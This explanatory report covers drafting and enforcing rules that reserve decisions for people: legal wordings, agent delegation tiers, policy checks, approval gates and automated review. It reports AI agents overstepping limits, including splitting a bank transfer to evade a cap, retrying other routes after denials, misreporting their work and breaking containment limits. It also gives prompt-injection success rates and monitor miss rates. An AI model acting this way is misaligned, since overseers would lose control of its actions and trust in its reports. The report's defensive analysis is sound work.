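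A drafter also has to allow ordinary computing. Anthropic exempts software that carries out a decision a person has already made, or applies a fixed rule without judging the individual. Without such an exemption, a strict rule could stop a website from enforcing an age limit.

### Four ways to word the limit

The GDPR and its UK version both apply to decisions that are "solely" automated. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person reviews it while the outcome can still change, can influence the outcome, has discretion to alter it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes the relevant data into account. The person must do this for every decision, so if a supervisor checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated.

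This wording covers decisions with no review or only token review, but it doesn't cover a person who reads every file carefully and still follows the score almost every time. The SCHUFA judgment closes part of that gap in the EU by treating some scores as decisions. In UK law, the phrase mostly triggers duties. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that an employer may choose between involving a person properly and automating the decision with safeguards. An organisation that copies the phrase into its own policy therefore has to add a prohibition if it wants one.

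California's phrase, "substantially replace", covers only decisions made without human involvement, as "solely" does, though it sounds broader. The abandoned wording, "substantially facilitate", was broader. According to LexBlog's *California's Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November* (2024), it covered technology whose output is a "key factor" for the person deciding, which would have included many scoring systems. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the rules to focus on the riskiest uses, simplify compliance and match other jurisdictions more closely. The agency may widen the definition again later.

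The word "replace" also causes difficulties. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* asks how substantially replacing a decision differs from replacing it, since both seem to mean that no person is involved, and whether the word covers a decision that was automated from the start. A lender that launches a new loan with instant automatic approval has arguably replaced nobody. The agency probably did not intend that loophole, and a drafter can avoid it by writing "make" instead. California's exemption for spreadsheets and calculators is still worth copying. It applies only if they do not replace human decisions, so a business can't escape the rules by building its refusals into a spreadsheet.

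A rule that "only a licensed professional may" make a decision, like California's SB 1120 for refusals of medical care, is easier to check. An inspector can look up the person's licence, and a licensing board can take it away. But many important decisions, such as whom to interview for a job, require no licence. A licence also shows only that its holder is competent, not that they paid attention to the case, and doctors are said to have signed Cigna's refusals in batches. OpenAI's version is looser. It requires "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" in tools that give tailored advice for which a licence is required, which could mean reading every answer or approving the product once.

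The fourth wording requires two people to verify a result, as the EU AI Act does for biometric matches. The result must be "separately verified and confirmed", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which protects against one careless or dishonest reviewer. The Act's introductory text, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, weakens that protection by allowing both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, who may already have decided that the match looks right. The wording also applies only when somebody acts on a match, so nobody has to check the faces that the software failed to match.

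The table shows how each wording applies when an insurer refuses a claim, using the ICO's test for "solely" and California's definition of "substantially replaces".

| How the insurer refuses the claim | "Solely automated" | "Substantially replaces" | "Only a licensed professional may" | "Two people must verify" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses and nobody looks | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
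| One licensed professional signs without reading | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the rule also requires a review | Forbidden |
| One trained but unlicensed person reads the file and agrees with the software | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Two trained but unlicensed people check the file separately and agree | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

"Solely automated" and "substantially replaces" lead to the same result in every case, so choosing between them matters less than defining real human involvement. The other two wordings cover who decides and how many people check. A drafter can combine them, for instance by requiring a licensed reviewer who has read the file and adding a second reviewer only for the most serious outcomes.

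### A delegation policy for an AI agent

These wordings suit a process that ends in one decision. An AI agent may take dozens of actions on the way, so an organisation needs a written delegation policy that states what the agent may do alone, what it may only propose and what it may never do. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) provide a template in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*. They argue that development teams now make these choices in prompts and software settings, where nobody outside the team reviews them.

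Before writing the policy, the team has to show that it needs an agent at all. A task suits an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can fix the number or order of the steps in advance.
- The work depends on unstructured material, such as clinical notes.
- The agent has to act across several systems.
- A person or the agent itself can detect a bad course before it does harm.
- The team can contain the risk, for example with reversible actions or human approval.
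- The team has set a measurable improvement that would justify the extra complexity, and a plan to check for it.

Some conditions rule out an agent however many criteria the task meets, such as a fixed procedure that already works well enough, outcomes that nobody can verify, or irreversible or high-stakes actions. Arora and colleagues apply the test to a proposed agent for reviewing software code and reject it. The steps are predictable, the material is structured, the tool only needs to read files, and the expected gain is small, so a language model with a suitable prompt would be enough.

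The other example, a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge, passes all six criteria. A coordinating agent directs three others. One compares the medicines in hospital and pharmacy records, another deals with insurers and outpatient bookings, and the third drafts instructions for the patient. The system is justified only if it cuts discharge delays and errors in reconciling medicines by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. The policy sorts the system's actions into three tiers.

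| Tier | What the agents may do | Discharge example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Act without human review | Read the patient's chart, compare medication lists, retrieve scheduling information |
| Advisory | Propose an action, which a person must approve | Flag differences between medication lists, draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| Prohibited | Never take the action, whatever their instructions | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |

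An agent may carry out an advisory action once a person approves it, but it may not carry out a prohibited action even with approval. For example, if a rule prohibits agents from sending discharge instructions, a member of staff has to send them even after a clinician has approved them.

The policy also requires the system to stop if information is missing from the chart for two hours, if a system it relies on fails, or if a clinician overrides it. When the medication agent and the insurance agent disagree, the coordinating agent must refer the conflict to a clinician instead of resolving it. After any change of model, the team must retest the boundaries between tiers and get clinical approval. This last requirement is easy to forget because the policy's wording stays the same when the software changes.

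The example also shows how hard it is to write a complete list. One agent works with insurers and booking systems, yet no tier includes booking an appointment or submitting a request for insurance approval. A team could interpret that omission as permission. A real policy therefore needs a default, and the safest is to treat any unlisted action as prohibited until someone assigns it to a tier. The ban on high-stakes actions also needs rewording. Read literally, it would disqualify the discharge system, because the system's mistakes could injure patients. The ban makes sense only if it refers to actions the agents take without a person's approval.

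Arora and colleagues developed the template with two senior practitioners, one from healthcare and one from business software. They present it as a starting point and say the next step is to test it on real systems. Nobody yet knows whether teams that use it write better limits or prevent more harm.

### When is an agent allowed to act?

The tiers sort actions by type, but the same type of action can be safe in one case and doubtful in the next. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a formal boundary that takes account of this. An agent may take an action only if four conditions hold:

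- Semantic: the action answers the request that the person actually made.
- Evidentiary: it rests on sources that are current and permitted.
- Procedural: it follows an approved method.
- Institutional: the agent has authority to take it.

In one example, an employee's trip needs rebooking because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use flight data less than 15 minutes old and the current travel policy. If it finds an ideal flight using last year's policy, it fails the evidentiary condition, even if the flight would have been allowed anyway.

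An agent often can't be certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb add a threshold:

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

R is the severity of the action, and α is the confidence required, which may rise with severity but never fall. Suppose a home insurer sets α at 90% for asking a customer to send a missing photo and at 99% for paying a claim of 4,000. For both actions, the agent is 98% sure of each of the four conditions. If the uncertainties are independent, the chance that all four conditions hold is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. If they overlap, it could be as high as 98%. Either way, the agent may ask for the photo but must refer the payment decision to a person. With independent uncertainties, it would need to be about 99.75% sure of each condition before it could pay the claim.

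In this scheme, an agent has no authority to make a reserved decision, such as refusing a claim when only a claims handler may do so. The institutional condition is false, so the probability is zero and cannot reach the threshold, however confident the agent is about the facts. If a drafter instead expresses the reservation as a very high threshold, such as 99.9%, a better model will eventually pass it, and so will an overconfident one.

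The formula's result is only as reliable as the probability put into it, and Armesto and Kolb accept that such estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed. Something other than the agent should also check the agent's confidence. They also point out that an authorised action can still be wrong, because the policy that authorises it may be harmful. They report no experiments, and both are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two of the systems they use as illustrations. For now the scheme is mainly useful as a checklist. In the travel example, writing down the $200 cap and the age of the data makes the decision easier to audit.

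### Common drafting faults

A rule can reserve the final decision for a person without covering the score that determines it. ICO's *What is ADM?* gives the example of an insurer that analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as safe or unsafe and bases the premium on the result. A rule that bars software from refusing cover would not prevent the insurer from quoting an "unsafe" driver a premium that nobody would pay. The drafter should trace the process backwards from the outcome, list every output that can remove, rank, price or delay a case, and make the rule apply to each one.

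An automated system can get round a size limit by splitting one large action into several smaller ones. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave language models a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and an explicit ban on splitting payments to avoid it. In one illustrative case, they asked for a $2,000 transfer, described as an internal correction. Without access to the payment tool, the model refused. With access, and with no block on forbidden payments, it said it would make two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice. The models were Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which are old by 2026 standards, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often a current agent would do this.

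Telling an agent not to split payments may not be enough, because a ban on splitting depends on intent, which is hard to check. A better rule would cap the total an agent may send to one recipient in a month, which software can check. The same applies to decisions that don't involve money. If a manager must approve any cut of more than ten hours in someone's shifts, the limit should apply to the total cut over a set period. Otherwise, a scheduling agent could remove two hours a week without approval.

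Steps that are each permitted may also combine to "create an impermissible aggregate outcome", as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a person who may draft payments and approve them, but may not do both for the same payment. In the home insurer's case, an agent might be allowed to ask customers for documents and to close claims after 14 days without a reply. If it asks for a receipt that the customer has lost and then closes the claim, it has refused the claim without using any tool labelled "refuse".

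One remedy is to write forbidden sequences into the rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looks for instructions such as "Never call X after Y", which simple code can check by comparing each action with the one before it. But if the insurer's agent sends a reminder between the request and the closure, this check misses the violation. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language that checks each proposed action against everything the agent has done so far. It can also compare details across steps, for example to see whether they concern the same claim. The drafter should therefore make the limit cover the whole history of a case: the agent may not close a claim while any document request is unanswered.

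An emergency exception can become routine even when each use seems reasonable. Suppose the insurer lets software decide claims alone "in exceptional circumstances". Managers use the exception after a storm in January and again in March, when several handlers are ill. By the summer they use it every Monday to clear the weekend's backlog, though nobody has decided to abandon the rule. The exception should therefore specify which events qualify, who can declare one and the date the exception ends. It should also set a deadline for reviewing the decisions made under it. The UK's rules for police require only a review "as soon as reasonably practicable", but an organisation writing its own rule can specify a number of days.

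### Redrafting a weak rule

Suppose the home insurer has this rule: "AI will not make significant claims decisions without appropriate human oversight, except in urgent cases." A manager under pressure can stretch "significant", "appropriate" and "urgent" to fit almost any process. The term "AI" leaves out simple scoring programs, and the rule requires no record and sets no consequences for breaking it. A stronger version might read as follows.

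1. This rule covers every decision to pay or refuse a home insurance claim, whatever kind of software the company uses. An offer below the amount claimed, a third request for documents and the closure of an unpaid claim all count as refusals.
2. Software may collect and summarise documents and recommend an outcome. It may not refuse a claim or remove one from the handlers' queue, whether by a single action or by several together.
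3. A trained claims handler with authority to pay the claim in full must make any refusal, before anyone tells the customer the outcome.
4. The handler must read the customer's account, the relevant policy terms and the evidence. A score or summary is not enough.
5. Software may pay claims of up to 1,000 in full. A handler must approve larger payments. All claims by one customer for the same event count as one claim.
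6. After a flood or storm, the claims director may let software make emergency payments of up to 2,000 per household for seven days. The director must record the reason, and a handler must review the payments within 30 days. This exception never permits a refusal.
7. The handler must record their name, the time, the software's recommendation, the evidence they read and their reasons.
8. A refusal that breaks this rule has no effect. The company must tell the customer, and a handler must decide the claim afresh within two working days. The claims director must suspend the software's part in refusals until someone has found and fixed the cause.

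The third clause requires the handler to have authority to pay the claim in full, because a handler who can only confirm a refusal or refer it upwards has little reason to disagree with the software. The emergency clause applies only to payments, since a family with a flooded house may need money the same day, but an insurer rarely has an urgent need to refuse a claim.

The first clause will be expensive because handlers will have to review every claim where the customer asked for slightly too much. The insurer may decide to exempt reductions of less than, say, 5%. If it does, the rule should state the figure instead of leaving staff to decide which reductions are too small to matter. Software can enforce parts of the rule, for example by holding a refusal letter until a handler releases it. It can also record which documents the handler opened, but it can't establish whether the handler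 thought about them.

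## Enforcing the rule on AI agents

The insurer's redrafted rule lets only a claims handler refuse a claim. If an AI agent works on those claims, the insurer needs software around the agent that stops a refusal from going out until a handler has approved it. Telling the agent the rule is not enough, because it may misapply the rule or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a customer's document.

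### From request to log entry

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a request to send a letter to a customer. Suppose the insurer's agent concludes that a policy does not cover a burst pipe and makes a tool call to refuse the claim.

The system first identifies which agent is making the call and whom it is acting for. Each agent should have its own account, linked to a responsible person and limited to the tools it needs for its work. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that links every agent's actions to a user. The insurer's agent might be allowed to read claims, draft letters and request a refusal, but not issue one.

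A policy check outside the model then compares the call with the company's rules. *Agentao* (2026) describes a check that can allow the call, refer it to a person or deny it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the deny rules first, then the rules that allow low-risk actions, and sending everything else to a person. With that order, a broad permission to send letters can't override a ban on sending refusals.

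The check also needs a record of earlier calls so that it can enforce limits on totals. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps running totals and blocks any call that would take a total over an explicit limit. If activity is merely unusual, the monitor holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half, so a threshold of 20 letters would become 30 and then 45. That may be a reasonable way to catch odd behaviour without constant interruptions, but it would not protect a reserved decision, because no person looks at the call.

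If the rule requires a person, the call stops at an approval gate until a handler releases it. If nobody answers, the call must stay blocked. Each approval should cover one refusal and the exact letter the handler saw, so that the agent can't change the wording afterwards. Users should not be able to switch the gate off. *PegasusAI Studio* always requires confirmation before an agent submits a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. It also requires confirmation before the agent changes files outside the user's project, since the agent could otherwise alter its own permissions. But the platform has an "autopilot" setting in which the agent acts without confirmation, and an insurer should not offer its handlers that setting for refusals.

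After approval, a separate service sends the letter, using a password or digital key that the agent does not have. An agent with the key could send letters without approval. The agent must also have no other way to reach the customer, such as an ordinary email account.

Finally, the system logs the call, the rule that applied, the handler's decision and the letter that went out. It should log denied calls too, and the agent should not be able to edit the log. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a policy check must always give the same result for the same input, or nobody can verify the log. If it does, an auditor can rerun the rule on a logged call and check that the results match.

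*Sapien* returns a denial to the agent so that it can correct itself without interrupting the user. The agent may then try another route. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. For a reserved decision, the deny rule should therefore block every route to the outcome, and repeated attempts should go to a person.

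### Prompts, checking models and fixed rules

A team can write a limit into the agent's instructions, have another model check each action, or put a fixed rule in code.

| Method | What it does well | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | Covers rules that are hard to define exactly, and makes breaches rarer | That the agent will follow it in a given case |
| Check by another model | Judges meaning, such as whether an email amounts to a refusal | That it will catch every breach or judge the same case the same way twice |
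| Fixed rule in code | Stops every call that matches the rule, if all calls pass through it | That it covers a breach nobody described in advance |

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls prompt instructions "Pretty Please" policies, and recommends them as guidance but not as enforcement. Tests support this. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in more than 98% of threat episodes without the policy in its prompt. With the policy there, it still made them in 13% to 15%, and it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Smaller models can do much worse. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 customer-service runs by GLM-4.7-Flash, and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B.

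An agent can become more likely to break a rule after seeing an earlier case, even one it handled correctly. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested models small enough to run on a user's own device and found that a single correct precedent made all of them break the rules more often. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning kept to the rules in 94.5% of episodes without a precedent and 47.1% with one, while Qwen3.8-27B fell only from 100% to 98.9%. A countermeasure brought most of the models back to almost perfect compliance. An insurer's agent works among thousands of earlier claims, so it might treat a handler's approval of one refusal as approval of the next.

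A separate checking model, or guard, reduces violations further but does not eliminate them. *AgentPolicyForge* trained a guard that brought forbidden calls down to about 8% of threat episodes. With PolicyGuard-4B, an existing guard, the figure was about 30%, though that guard wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of legitimate requests. A refusal is not really reserved for people if one attempt in twelve gets past the check.

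Fixed rules are the most reliable method when a programmer can describe the forbidden action exactly, and they do not always make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short pieces of code to check each call against the database before it ran. Agents completed more of their tasks because some of the blocked calls would have silently corrupted data they needed later. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), enforcement cut successful attacks to less than a quarter and wrongly blocked 4 of 250 harmless runs.

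An agent can do less when a company combines many strict rules. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) checked which tools an agent could use together. Its default mode blocked 71.0% of tool pairs and 90.7% of groups of three, whereas an alternative mode blocked 32.5% and 47.4%. An agent that can rarely use two tools together is of little use, and staff will look for ways around such a system. A company can keep rules narrower by applying them only when the danger arises. In one of the paper's scenarios, the agent can upload files until it reads confidential data, after which the system blocks anything outbound.

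For the insurer, a fixed rule can hold every call to the refusal and closure tools for a handler's approval. This barely reduces the agent's usefulness, because a handler has to decide those cases anyway. The rule would miss an ordinary email telling a customer that the company "can't help with the pipe", so a checking model can read outgoing emails and send doubtful ones to a handler. If the insurer can't accept occasional misses, it can restrict the agent to sending letters that staff have already written.

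### What happens when users are asked constantly

An approval gate works only if the person approving reads the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless.

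Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a test, but not what it measured. They caught the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They may have been less careful than real users, because they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. But that was true throughout the session, so it doesn't explain why they got worse.

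Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that in practice let it run almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

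Repeated approval is therefore poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that users may approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that stops asking about an action because users have always approved it may be treating their fatigue as permission.

Asking people to approve larger units of work can help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask the user to approve a plan instead of every step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste more than danger, but they at least suggest that people read the plans. But an agent may depart from an approved plan, so a reserved action still needs separate approval.

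The content of the request also matters. If the insurer's agent asks to close a claim, the handler may see only harmless tidying up. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) includes an interface that links a request to the agent's earlier steps and shows their combined consequence. This could show the handler that the claim is still unpaid, so closing it would amount to refusing it.

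Removing approval requests also has a drawback. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an AI agent for five tasks and generally rated the results a success, but some regretted that it had acted without asking, especially when it handled email. The paper calls this "delegation regret".

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied a wider range of complaints. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent doing a task in a way the user had not expected, for example by exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. They then surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Users who had not experienced a given failure also thought it harder to spot than those who had. An organisation can't rely on staff to notice a serious breach afterwards, which is a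 good reason to keep a gate on the few grave actions even when removing it from hundreds of trivial ones.

### Replacing approvals with automated review

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Instead of asking the user to approve risky actions, the system has another model check them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check. For other actions, the checking model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is no, it reviews the action again with more careful reasoning.

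The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete shared copies of the code, the check should block the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

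In Anthropic's early tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of those cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, later attacked the check with synthetic misbehaviour, and Anthropic's improvements cut the check's miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

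In the study with 1,053 testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had stopped. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

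How much a check helps also depends on the agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.83% succeeded when OpenAI's automated review was on. With Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% succeeded without a check and none succeeded with auto mode. OpenAI has since updated its review, so the comparison may be out of date.

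These results support automated review of programming commands, where the usual alternative is a tired user clicking "approve". But however accurate the review is, it can't replace a person when a rule reserves the decision for one. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also lets organisations add "hard denies", which are actions the check should never approve, even if a user asks. A model still has to recognise the action, so a hard deny is less certain than a fixed rule in code.

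### How AI companies run their own research

Companies that build AI agents now hand them a large share of their own research, and people can hardly approve each step of that work case by case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, which Apollo Research published in November 2026, collects the companies' figures. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. Anthropic reports no measured part of this work in which Claude operates fully autonomously. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents do 5.7 days of work for every day a person works.

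People review very little of this activity for safety. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent sessions each week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. That is one flagged record in 2,000, and at most about one in a million of all records on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions reach human review. These numbers cover dedicated safety review and don't include other checks, such as an engineer reading an agent's code before using it.

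Monitoring also happens after an agent acts, so it can't replace an approval gate. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Companies have delegated decisions less than any other part of the work. Senior staff and safety committees still make the major go/no-go decisions, and people still set the broad direction of research. Below that level, the human role is shrinking. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues that companies should list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving large training runs, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. It also recommends disclosing whether reviewers catch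 bad proposals and whether an agent has ever made a reserved decision. Agents at several companies have already broken limits meant to contain them, so a list without technical enforcement would offer little protection.

The main reason for delegating more is speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems is speeding up the company's work. As the delegated work gets faster, the remaining human steps take up a larger share of the total time. In a ten-day project with eight days of experiments and two of human review, dropping the review would save 20% of the time. If agents make the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 days, and dropping the same review would save 71%. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

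Competition adds to the pressure, because companies expect that an early lead in using AI to build AI could become permanent. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, they expect that between 2027 and 2028 agents will become able to run the whole process without people. A company that wants to keep a decision with a person should therefore commit to it before the delay puts it at a competitive disadvantage, and should not let the research team waiting for an answer decide whether to keep that requirement.

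Apollo Research has a commercial interest in this debate because it is setting up a team to build products for monitoring AI agents, as it announced in January (Apollo Research, 2026). But the figures on delegation and review come from the AI companies' own documents, and those companies have little reason to understate how much people review.

### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft wants to build limits into the models themselves. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that people can understand, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. An agent that broke a rule to finish its task would therefore have failed, even if the result was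 exactly what the user wanted. This requirement addresses a common cause of overreach, since developers usually reward agents for completing tasks.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use the code in training after that, so nobody yet knows how well models trained on it will behave.

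Training of this kind may carry over to situations that no programmer foresaw, which a fixed rule cannot do. But like an instruction in a prompt, it only makes a forbidden action less likely. A model that accepts correction also helps only if someone can correct it. A company that uses Microsoft's models to handle insurance claims would still need to withhold the key to the letter system from the model and have a handler approve each refusal.

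## Keeping a decision-support product advisory

An approval gate stops software from acting alone, but the person approving may still accept whatever the software recommends. Whether they can judge a recommendation depends partly on how the product presents it and how much time they have. US rules on clinical software probably contain the most detailed official test of when a product only advises. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, explains the test in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026).

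Under a 2016 law, decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. Software that fails any of them is a device, so its maker must follow the FDA's device rules and may need clearance or approval before selling it. Such software can still be sold legally, and the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

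### The four criteria

Under the first criterion, software is a device if it analyses medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as a heart trace. Software may use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, but repeated readings from a continuous monitor form a pattern. It may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself. This criterion has little to do with who decides, so software that analyses an image and lists possible diagnoses is a device even if a doctor chooses freely among them.

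The second criterion requires the software to work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, clinical guidelines and drug labels. Accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed research, must support the information's relevance to the patient's care. A maker that adds a new kind of data because it improves predictions may therefore turn its product into a device.

The third criterion requires the software to support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. A list of treatments meets this criterion, even if the software ranks them, but a specific diagnosis or instruction does not. Software that gives advice directly to patients also fails, so a calculator that people with diabetes use to work out their insulin dose is a device.

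The fourth criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends giving the professional:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, and how good those data must be
- a plain description of how the algorithm works, what data it was built on and how it performed in clinical studies
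- the relevant facts about this patient, including anything missing or unexpected

The most important information should come first, because too much detail can also prevent a proper review. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion even if its explanations are good, because the professional is unlikely to have time to read them.

One of the FDA's examples shows how demanding the criterion is. A program suggests several follow-up options after a mammogram, and the doctor has enough time and training to consider them. The maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The program is still a device, because the doctor can't see which information the program took from the patient's record or which factors most influenced its suggestions. The maker has also not shown that it tested the algorithm on separate data.

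Language models make a proper review harder. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on legal liability for misdiagnosis, argues that they fail the criterion. It points out that a model's explanation of its answer is another output, not a record of how it reached the answer, and that a model may cite a real study that does not support its claim. But a doctor needs grounds for checking the recommendation more than a trace of the model's calculations. A product could supply those grounds by linking its advice to the exact passage in a guideline and the matching entry in the patient's record, though the doctor would still need time to follow the links.

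### Features that turn software into a device

The guidance pairs products that the FDA does not intend to regulate with slightly different versions that it does.

| Product the FDA leaves alone | Version it regulates | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
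| The same product | Also uses genetic data with no established relevance | Unproven input |
| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, age, other conditions and the patient's preferences | Also analyses brain scans | Image analysis |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Signal analysis |
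| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | Produces the findings from the image itself | Image analysis |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate action | Urgency and near real-time data |

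A doctor who sees a raised long-term risk of heart disease can check the inputs, order another test and discuss the result at the next appointment. If the warning is about the next 24 hours, the doctor may have to act before checking anything. The FDA does not state where urgency begins. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that makers can't tell which prediction period requires review. Another example in the FDA's guidance treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as urgent without mentioning any period, so predicting more than 24 hours ahead may not be enough to avoid review.

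The treatment plan example shows that a product can become a device without any change in the doctor's role. In both versions, the doctor is supposed to review, revise and finalise the plan. The second version is a device because it analyses scans, and the FDA has long regulated software that interprets images. The test is therefore better at identifying products that need outside checks than products that make decisions.

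### What changed from 2022

All the products in the table's left-hand column can give a single answer, whether a risk, a plan or a recommended drug. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave one answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease.

An industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the agency in February 2023 to withdraw that guidance. MedTech Dive reported that some companies, including Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, had found the guidance's clarity helpful. The FDA rejected the petition in January 2025. According to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025), the agency argued that Congress had written "recommendations" in the plural, and that innovation was worth little without assurance that products were safe and effective.

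A year later the FDA relaxed its position without asking for public comment. It now intends to use "enforcement discretion" when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion, but in those cases the agency chooses not to apply the device rules. The FDA could withdraw this permission without changing its reading of the law, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out, so a company that builds its business on a single-answer product takes a risk.

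Under the new guidance, a product can also use a wider range of patient information and provide less technical detail about its algorithm. Urgency now matters mainly under the fourth criterion instead of the third, but this changes little in practice because a product must meet all four.

### Is one recommendation still advice?

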